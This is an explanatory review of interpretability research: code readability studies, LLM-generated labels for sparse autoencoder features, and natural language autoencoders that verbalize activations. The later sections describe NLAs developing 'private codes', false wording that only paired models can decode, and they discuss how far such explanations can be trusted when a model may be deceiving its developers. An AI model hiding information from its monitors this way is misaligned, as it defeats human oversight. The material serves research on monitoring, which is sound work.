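Uninformative names made little difference to the students or to these two models. Scrambled flow lowered accuracy for all of them. Misleading names lowered the models' accuracy by 11 or 12 points but the students' by only 2.4, about three answers out of roughly 120, which could easily be chance. The students took about a minute longer per question on the altered code, so they may have kept up their accuracy by working more slowly.

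The study probably understates how much good names help, because the researchers replaced function names with a neutral one, `myFunct`, in every version except the misleading one. Even the "original" version therefore lacked its most useful name. When Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time, changing the function's name lowered summary scores the most.

Students and models partly struggled with the same functions. The correlation between their accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four models trained to reason, and 0.10 or less for the other three. A correlation of 1 would mean that they found exactly the same functions hard.

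The most experienced students scored higher with misleading names than with the originals (56% compared with 40%), and no model showed this pattern. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen infer that experts rely on structure rather than names. But these "experts" were undergraduates with more than a year's experience in the language, with only 15 for Python and 11 for JavaScript.

The comparison suggests that people and models both struggle with obscure code, but that small models are more easily misled by names than people are. It can't show whether frontier models are too. Gemini 3 Pro's result on CRUXEval suggests that the strongest models may be much less affected, at least on short functions.

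### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models' difficulty with obscure code as a cheap measure of interpretability. It scores programmatic policies, which are programs that decide what a player or robot does next. The score, called LINT, depends on whether one language model can explain a program well enough for another to rebuild it.

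First, GPT-4 explains the program in plain language, without jargon or line-by-line instructions. A second copy of GPT-4, which sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, then writes a new program. For a program P, the score is

LINT(P) = B(P, rebuild(explain(P)))

where B measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 to 1. For a game-playing policy, B can be the share of situations in which both programs choose the same action. The second copy makes five attempts, and the best one counts.

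To validate the score, Bashir and colleagues checked that it fell when code was harder to read. Ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials, all scored 1. Ten programs for the same tasks, taken from a contest for unreadable C code, all scored 0. The researchers also took 20 computer-written policies for the strategy game MicroRTS and added lines that had no effect on play. The rebuilt policy matched 94.5% of the original's actions with no added lines, 86.6% with 10 and 73.2% with 23. Another policy picked at random from the same set matched 73.3%, so by this measure the explanation was no better than a random pick when 23 lines were added.

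The policies played the same as before, so the score fell because of how the code looked. Bashir and colleagues count this as a success because they assume that obfuscated code is less interpretable. That makes sense for a measure of legibility, but by the same reasoning a drop caused by unfamiliar names would count in the metric's favour. The experiments don't show how large such a drop would be, because the contest programs differ from ordinary ones in both structure and names. Bashir and colleagues warn that a program can score too low if it is written in a language the model did not learn in training.

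A program can also score too high. If a function called `factorial` computes factorials, GPT-4 can explain it from the name alone, and the second copy can write a correct version from memory. The two programs then behave identically, although neither copy had to follow the code. Reliance on the name would show in the score only if the program did something its name did not suggest.

### Readable code can be hard to understand

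Good names and a familiar language don't guarantee that anyone understands a program. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examined programs by FunSearch, a system that repeatedly has a language model write new versions of a program and keeps the ones that perform best. FunSearch's creators had said its programs tend to be interpretable.

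The programs solve a packing problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule, BestFit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch's programs instead give every bin a score and choose the bin with the highest score.

One of them, c12, is a list of conditions that Herrmann and Pallez could interpret fairly easily. It puts an item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units of space. Otherwise, it looks for a bin that would have more than 21 units left. It never chooses anything in between, so several of its conditions have no effect.

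Another program, c14, is only a few lines of Python but much harder to understand. It computes a score for each bin from a formula and then subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin. Herrmann and Pallez, specialists in such problems, could not work out the effect of this from the code. They ran c14 on 50,000 items, compared its choices with those of a simpler rule, and found that unless an item fills a bin exactly, c14 usually opens a new bin when the existing ones would have less than about 20 units left, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They conclude that they had to study c14 much as they would have studied a black box.

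Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter standard for interpretability than simulatability. They asked whether a reader could tell from the code that the program would beat BestFit. They found that a reader could not do this for c14, although anyone patient enough could work out by hand where it would put a particular item.

They reached the same verdict on a program from a later system called EoH, even though this program has descriptive names and comments. One line adds 0.8 to the score of bins with a lot of space left and only 0.3 to the others. The program picks the bin with the highest score, so this favours emptier bins, but the comment says the adjustment is "to penalize large bins". A language model that summarised the program from its comments would get this step backwards.

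Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two thresholds, a and b. It puts an item in the best-fitting bin if that leaves at most a units. If not, it uses a bin that would have more than b units left, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. With well-chosen thresholds, versions of this rule used slightly fewer bins than c12, c14 and the EoH program, even on the kinds of data those programs had been developed for. It is also easy to explain why the rule works. In c12's data, for example, no item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with less space than that can't take another item, and it helps to leave a bin in that state only when it is nearly full.

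## Language-model labels for the parts of a neural network

Training a neural network produces only numbers, so its parts lack the names a programmer would give the parts of a program. Researchers increasingly ask a language model to label these parts, as in the earlier example, "legal contracts", and often have a language model score the labels too. They call this automated interpretability.

A reviewer can check a misleading variable name against the surrounding code, but someone reading a label for part of a network often has only the label's score to judge it by. It therefore matters a lot what the score measures.

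### Neurons and features

While a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each number is the output of one neuron. Labelling neurons one by one works badly because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

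A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction (a list of numbers as long as x), and each f is how strongly that feature fires. For any given token, nearly all the f's are zero. The SAE's encoder computes the f's, and its decoder holds the directions.

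Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. One feature fires on DNA sequences and another on Arabic script. A member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He had a confident explanation for the median feature but couldn't guess what the median neuron represented.

### Writing the labels

The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. OpenAI released labels and scores for every GPT-2 neuron and described the labels as imperfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later tested labels from this project and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

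An SAE can have millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the method for labelling them:

1. Run the network on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires, and highlight the tokens it fires on.
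3. Have a language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, write a short label for what the highlighted tokens have in common.
4. Give the label and some new excerpts to a language model, and have it predict where the feature fires.
5. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activations.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the excerpts with the strongest activations produced specific labels that often failed to cover excerpts with weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative.

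### Scoring the labels

There are three common ways to score a label. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. In detection, the model predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the model is given excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires.

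The research group EleutherAI explains how labels go wrong with the example of a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose it fires with strength 8 each time, and the test uses these four texts:

- Please don't stop now
- We won't stop here
- The bus stop closed
- She bought red apples

In this example, each word counts as one token and the model applies every label perfectly. If the label is "the word 'stop'", the model predicts 8 for all three occurrences of "stop", although the feature fires on only two. Across the 16 words, the true values and the predictions have variances of 7 and 9.75 and a covariance of 6.5, so the simulation score is 6.5/√(7 × 9.75) = 0.79. In detection, the model is wrong only about the bus stop. For fuzzing, the first two texts each appear in two copies, one with "stop" marked and one with a different word marked. The model gets all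 four right.

| Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| "stop" | 0.79 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.68 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The label "stop" leaves out the context but still gets a perfect fuzzing score. Paulo and colleagues report that, in practice, labels that name the right token but not its context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection.

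Detection reveals the mistake here only because one of the non-firing texts mentions a bus stop. If a random sentence replaced that text, the label "stop" would get a perfect score on all three measures. Researchers usually pick the non-firing texts at random, and few random texts contain any particular word. EleutherAI calls such texts a weak test of whether a label is precise enough.

Published detection and fuzzing scores are often AUCs rather than counts. An AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

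Scores also depend on the model doing the scoring. In EleutherAI's fuzzing tests, Llama 3 70B largely failed to recognise wrongly marked texts, even though the wrong marks were on random words. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices like these account for most of the variation in label scores. Simulation doesn't need marked or non-firing texts, but EleutherAI estimated that, at 2024 prices, it would cost $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini, compared with $125 for detection or fuzzing.

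### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

One mechanism test for this method is to remove everything a network has learned and see whether the label scores fall. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

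They trained SAEs on the normal version of each model and on three randomised versions. The first replaced all the model's weights with random numbers. The second kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token on input, and randomised everything else. The third was the model before any training. All three are useless at predicting text. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

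Heap and colleagues also included a noise control, which used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Labels for this version should score no better than chance.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In small models such as the 70-million-parameter one, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained versions was narrower in larger models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference in the two models where the researchers tried it.

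One measure did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues took the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. If a feature fires on only one token, that share is 1 and the entropy is 0. The more evenly the activation is spread over many tokens, the higher the entropy.

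In the trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract patterns. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control also had high entropy and its labels predicted nothing. In the largest model, only the trained version had features with both high entropy and a high label score. One of these, in a middle layer, fires on many different numbers in street addresses. Its label, which describes numbers used as identifiers, scored 0.957.

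### Why one word is easy to label

A randomised network still receives the same embedding each time a given word appears. Its random weights scramble the embedding in a similar way each time, so "vegetables" produces similar activations wherever it occurs. An SAE can then learn a feature for those activations. The excerpts for the feature all contain the same highlighted word, so the labelling model uses that word as the label and the scoring model checks for it.

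Heap and colleagues list such a feature from a fully randomised network. Its label, which is about the word "vegetables", scored 0.960. In another randomised network, the label for a feature that fires on the ampersand scored a perfect 1.000. Both labels are correct, but they describe the text that went into the network, not anything the network learned.

A wrong label can also score well if it leads the scoring model to the right word. One feature in a randomised network fires on "hand". Llama labelled it "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", although three of the five texts listed use the phrase "on the other hand". The label scored 0.917, presumably because the scoring model, given this label, will accept almost any text in which "hand" is marked.

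One feature from a trained network would be easy for a person to name, but its label scored lower than the one for the random network's "hand" feature. All five of its listed texts are about the company Procter & Gamble, and it fires on a piece of the word "Procter". Llama described it as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and this label scored 0.713.

Llama labelled another trained feature as parts of surnames, and the label scored 0.900. But the five listed texts all mention actresses, which the label misses. Three mention Angelina Jolie, and the others mention Lena Dunham and Olivia Colman. Five texts are too few to be sure that the feature is about actresses, but someone who saw only the high score would have no reason to look further.

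EleutherAI identifies single-word features by placing a word that activates a feature among 19 random tokens. If the feature still fires, it doesn't depend on context. In a sample of GPT-2 features, a substantial share of those in the early layers passed this test, so trained networks have single-word features too.

Even in a trained network, a feature that seems to represent a single word can be more complicated. Bricken and colleagues found features that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. When they gave the SAE more features, the "P" feature split into many, each firing on "P" in a different context and affecting the network's predictions differently. The label "the letter P" was accurate for the first SAE, but it left out distinctions the network made.

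### An earlier test on a one-layer network

Bricken and colleagues had already compared trained and random networks in 2023 and found a clear difference. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of a single-layer language model, which kept the same numbers but destroyed any structure training had given them.

Many features in the SAE for the shuffled network responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would explain. According to Heap and colleagues, the label scores in that study also separated the two networks well.

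Model size may explain much of the disagreement, since Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in small models. The two studies also used different scores. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to predict how strongly a feature fires, using examples from its full range of strengths, which is harder than recognising a correctly marked word.

The earlier study's SAE took its input from the output of neurons inside the layer, whereas the SAEs in the later study took theirs from the residual stream. The residual stream is a running total that starts with the token's embedding and that every layer adds to. Single words are probably easier to pick out there, although neither study tested this.

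### Random directions inside an SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and left the language model unchanged. They also tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

The artificial data combined 3,200 features, about 20 at a time, into lists of 100 numbers. Some features appeared far more often than others, as in real networks. Four types of SAE trained on this data all reconstructed it fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reproduce a network's activations without finding the parts that produced them, so a good label for one of its features may describe something the network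 doesn't use.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. But TopK's advantage disappeared on a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK were competitive with the fully trained version.

For the real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, the researchers labelled 200 features from each SAE and scored the labels by detection, using 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. Labels averaged 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the best of the partly random SAEs. In that partly random SAE, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction, so in a space with thousands of dimensions it had practically no chance of reaching any particular true feature.

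The comparison is weaker evidence about labels than it appears from the two numbers. Labels depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and this version restricted only the decoder, so the encoder could still learn useful firing patterns. The version with a random, frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for labels. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, so label scores can detect a large loss of structure in an SAE. Even the random features were computed from the activations of a trained language model, so some of them may have captured things the model had learned.

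Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't establish that a network has interesting features. This matters for anyone who uses such averages to compare architectures.

### Agreement with people

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found no sign that language models give high scores to features that people find meaningless. Such a pattern would suggest a bias specific to language models. They used a task called intruder detection, which needs no label. The judge sees five short texts and has to pick the only one that does not activate the feature, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

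People picked the intruder 65% of the time on 56 features from a small language model, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations. The features that were easy for people were mostly easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet too (rank correlation 0.85). People also found most features more interpretable than Claude did, which is the opposite of what a bias towards patterns that only language models can detect would have produced.

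The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know SAEs well, so other people might do worse. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Scores that use labels matched human judgment less closely. Fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with people's accuracy at finding intruders, and detection scores at 0.50.

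People and language models see the same evidence, a handful of texts with certain words highlighted, so their agreement doesn't establish that a label captures what the network computes. If four of the texts have "vegetables" highlighted and the fifth has random words, a person will easily find the intruder, even if the feature comes from a network with random weights. Paulo and Belrose tested only a trained model, so it remains unclear whether human judges would distinguish trained from randomised networks any better than fuzzing does.

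### What a feature does

A label based on the texts that activate a feature can also completely miss what the feature does to the network's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6.

EleutherAI describes a similar case, in which a feature fires on function words and punctuation that seem unrelated. Llama's first explanation identified no pattern beyond that. When Llama also received the words that the feature makes more likely, such as "she" and "her", its revised explanation mentioned female pronouns. According to EleutherAI, the true explanation is "this feature promotes gendered pronouns".

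A direct way to check a label is to change the feature while the network runs and see whether the output changes as the label implies. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied this test to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons, and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels. Paulo and colleagues proposed a score for SAE features that measures how much easier it is to guess the label from the network's output when the feature has been changed.

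Changing features is not a complete safeguard either. Korznikov and colleagues tried to use features to edit single facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris. The best partly random SAE scored 0.73, and the fully trained one scored 0.72.

### Vocabulary and weak scoring

Most of the overlap between trained and randomised networks comes from weak scoring. A language model can correctly label a feature "the word 'vegetables'" in either kind of network, so it is a mistake to take a high average score as evidence that the network has learned concepts.

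Better scoring could fix much of this. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both recommend comparing scores with those of randomised baselines. Researchers could also test labels on texts that contain the right word in the wrong context, as in the bus stop example, and report entropy alongside the score.

Vocabulary matters more for the labels themselves, because labelling models tend to turn a word into a familiar concept. Llama, for example, described "hand" in terms of body parts. It labelled another feature from a randomised network as titles or nouns for "medical professionals or maternal figures". The listed texts all contain the word "Mother", but they include the Queen Mother and a French mother sauce. Both labels are confabulations (fluent claims that the evidence doesn't support), yet the second scored 0.897. A safety reviewer who read it would think the network had a concept of motherhood,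 even though its weights were random.

The labels for Procter & Gamble and the actresses went wrong in the opposite direction, because Llama described the form of the highlighted tokens and overlooked the subject of the texts. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the reason, since the company and the people are famous. A stronger model than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, would probably do better, and it might also help to have a model revise its labels over several rounds or write them in a structured format. But a stronger model wouldn't remove the overlap between trained and randomised networks, because many of the single-word labels are already correct.

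None of these experiments tests the effect of wording, so they can't show how much familiar vocabulary raises a label's score. To find out, researchers could translate a feature's excerpts into a language that is rare in the labelling model's training data and highlight the corresponding words. The feature's firing pattern would stay the same, so any drop in the labels' accuracy would come from the labelling model's difficulty with the language.

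## Translating a model's internal state into sentences

Each SAE feature label describes one piece of a network, so researchers have to combine many labels to understand a whole activation. In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a method that turns an entire activation into a few sentences of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

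People can read these sentences without special training, which makes the method attractive for safety work. But an NLA can only describe a state in words it has learned to use, and it first learns them from another language model.

### Two models and a round trip

Researchers build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. The two are trained together, so the verbalizer learns to favour explanations that led to close reconstructions, and the reconstructor gets better at using them.

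The loss is the average squared error of the round trip:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the reconstruction. To calculate the error, one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the mean of all the activations. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time.

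Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and only four activations occurred, all equally often: (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first number is 2 for legal text and −2 for recipes. The mean is (0, 0), and each activation's squared distance from it is 2² + 1² = 5. If every explanation is just "legal text" or "recipe", the best possible reconstructions are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the squared error is always 1. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, even though the explanations leave out the second number.

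The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. They point out that the loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable.

### Claude's summaries as a starting point

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

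Claude reads a snippet of text, without seeing any activations, and lists the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine another model's internal processing, and that this introduces unknown biases. The first stage of training, on Claude's summaries, gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 on its own. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned from the summaries, and Claude's style of short paragraphs with bold headings persists to the end.

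In summer 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how much an NLA depends on these summaries. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied what Claude wrote. In one version, they told Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

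At several points in training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the NLAs' claims about a text were plausible, meaning true of that text:

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but the one with the implausible start made about a tenth as many plausible claims. Training barely corrected the false statements it started with. The ordinary NLA also became less accurate as it trained, despite its sensible start.

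One likely reason is that the reconstruction can work even when very little of the explanation is true. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. Another NLA, trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements can also help if they vary with the text in a regular way, because the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood indicates.

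The summaries' influence has limits, however. In another version, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer initially repeated it every time, but it disappeared from all explanations within the first 12% of the main training. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, the share of explanations that mentioned the city fell to 9% within 100 training steps and to 0.6% within 200. A sentence that is the same in every explanation provides no information about a particular activation and uses up limited space. Training therefore removes wording that doesn't help the reconstructor, but it doesn't necessarily remove false wording.

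These experiments used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training run for that model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger NLAs.

### Private codes

Reconstruction scores can't detect wording that is consistently wrong. In the example above, suppose the verbalizer wrote "recipe" for legal text and "legal text" for recipes, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The reconstructions and the FVE would be identical, but anyone reading the explanations would mistake each kind of text for the other. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this holds for any consistent relabelling that the reconstructor undoes.

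Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied small NLAs using texts built from fixed templates with slots for facts, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the NLA developed what Dingeto calls private codes, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on.

To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Changing a statement in a slot that carried a code affected the reconstruction 53 to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23% of the time with the independent one, while true statements still worked. The false wording therefore had a meaning that only the verbalizer and its original reconstructor shared.

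It is less clear whether large NLAs develop codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. This rules out a code that relies on exact word choice or order. It is weaker evidence against a code like the swap of "recipe" and "legal text", which could survive translation. Denamganaï tried different reconstructors on two NLAs Anthropic had released. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of a private code, but the Gemma-3-12B NLA's own reconstructor worked somewhat better on its explanations than an outside one did.

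Dingeto also tested Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing specific claims with false ones. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably changed the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In this case, the missing facts were mostly absent from the activation, so the verbalizer was filling gaps rather than hiding information in a code.

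Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, is to train the model under study rather than the NLA. While the model learns to predict text, simple linear predictors also have to read chosen content from its activations, such as whether certain words appeared recently:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w × content-prediction loss

The weight w sets how much the second task matters. In the template experiment, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

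The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, where 44% of the context words an NLA stated were correct with RECAP and 6% without it. A newly trained linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, was more reliable than the NLA's text. It ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without it. Keeping 64 words readable did not clearly worsen the model's text prediction, but keeping 512 readable did. RECAP covers only content that someone chose in advance, and it ensures that the model stores this content but not that it uses it.

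### Confabulation and usefulness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 check an NLA's claims against the text that the model under study, Claude Opus 4.6, had been reading. Claims about the theme of a text held up far more often than specific ones:

| Type of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| Named person, place or thing | 28% |
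| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

The false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, since these were more often true. But these figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what the model is doing with the text.

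Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. In the Claude models, confabulation stayed roughly constant during training, even though this difference might be expected to reduce it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, scored explanations with an index that combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects. In three open models, this index rose during training along with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which measures reconstruction quality. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

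The explanations also became more useful. Lek and colleagues asked a language model questions about a text but showed it only the NLA's explanation. So that the model couldn't rely on the general topic, they used pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of the main training, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right explanation as with the explanation of the other text. Within a few hundred updates, it was three to eleven times as probable.

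An explanation can be mostly false and still useful because a reader often needs only part of it. Of the claims made by Anthropic's released Qwen NLA, 92.6% were unsupported or contradicted, yet a reader with only its explanations picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 98% of the time. When one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA gave wrong names such as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", but it correctly identified that the text was stating someone's real name, which is enough to guess roughly what comes next.

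Lek and colleagues argue that the standard loss is part of the problem. The reconstructor has to give a single best guess, so information that leaves the average of the possible activations unchanged doesn't improve the score. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows it down to left or right is informative, but the average is still zero, so the best guess stays the same.

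Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. The noisy copy might be compatible with both "up" and "right", and the explanation then settles it. Flow-NLA kept nearly all the usefulness and reduced confabulation, although most claims were still unsupported or contradicted:

| Model | False or unsupported claims, standard (%) | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA (%) | Correct continuation, standard (%) | Correct continuation, Flow-NLA (%) |
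|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 96.0 | 95.4 |

Another option is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for the last 50 rounds of training and substantially improved the accuracy of claims that a judge could check. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and noncommittal. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, replace free description with two steps. Their system first tries to recover the original text from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions using the recovered text. This method led to fewer invented details, such as patients' names.

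### Identifying a state and explaining it

Even an explanation with no false claims about the text might not explain anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of a two-part explanation: a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Changing the second part to "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would then affect the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction, whether or not the model was softening bad news.

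Researchers can test such a claim by intervening in the model, as with GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons. When Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Reconstruction includes no comparable test that would expose a wrong account of the model's reasoning.

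Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers treat NLA explanations as hypotheses and check them by other methods. They object that these checks are hardest to carry out where people most want to use an NLA, such as when a model may be deceiving its developers and nobody knows its real aims. They propose that reports list the identifying and explanatory parts separately, and mark the explanatory part as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention test.

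Denamganaï measured a related gap, between recognising a conversation and getting its details right. On the scoring scale, 0% was what readers could achieve with mismatched evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. Readers given Qwen's explanations scored 58 to 74% at recognising which conversation a description belonged to. They then had to pick the true description from alternatives that differed in one or two claims. On this task, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

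A developer who has the conversation should read it rather than an NLA's account of it. An NLA is worth using to learn what the conversation does not show, and Anthropic's strongest evidence is about such cases.

### Edited explanations and independent checks

If an explanation captures something the model uses, editing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude normally ends the next line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before Claude began the next, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit.

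The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two results and added it to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

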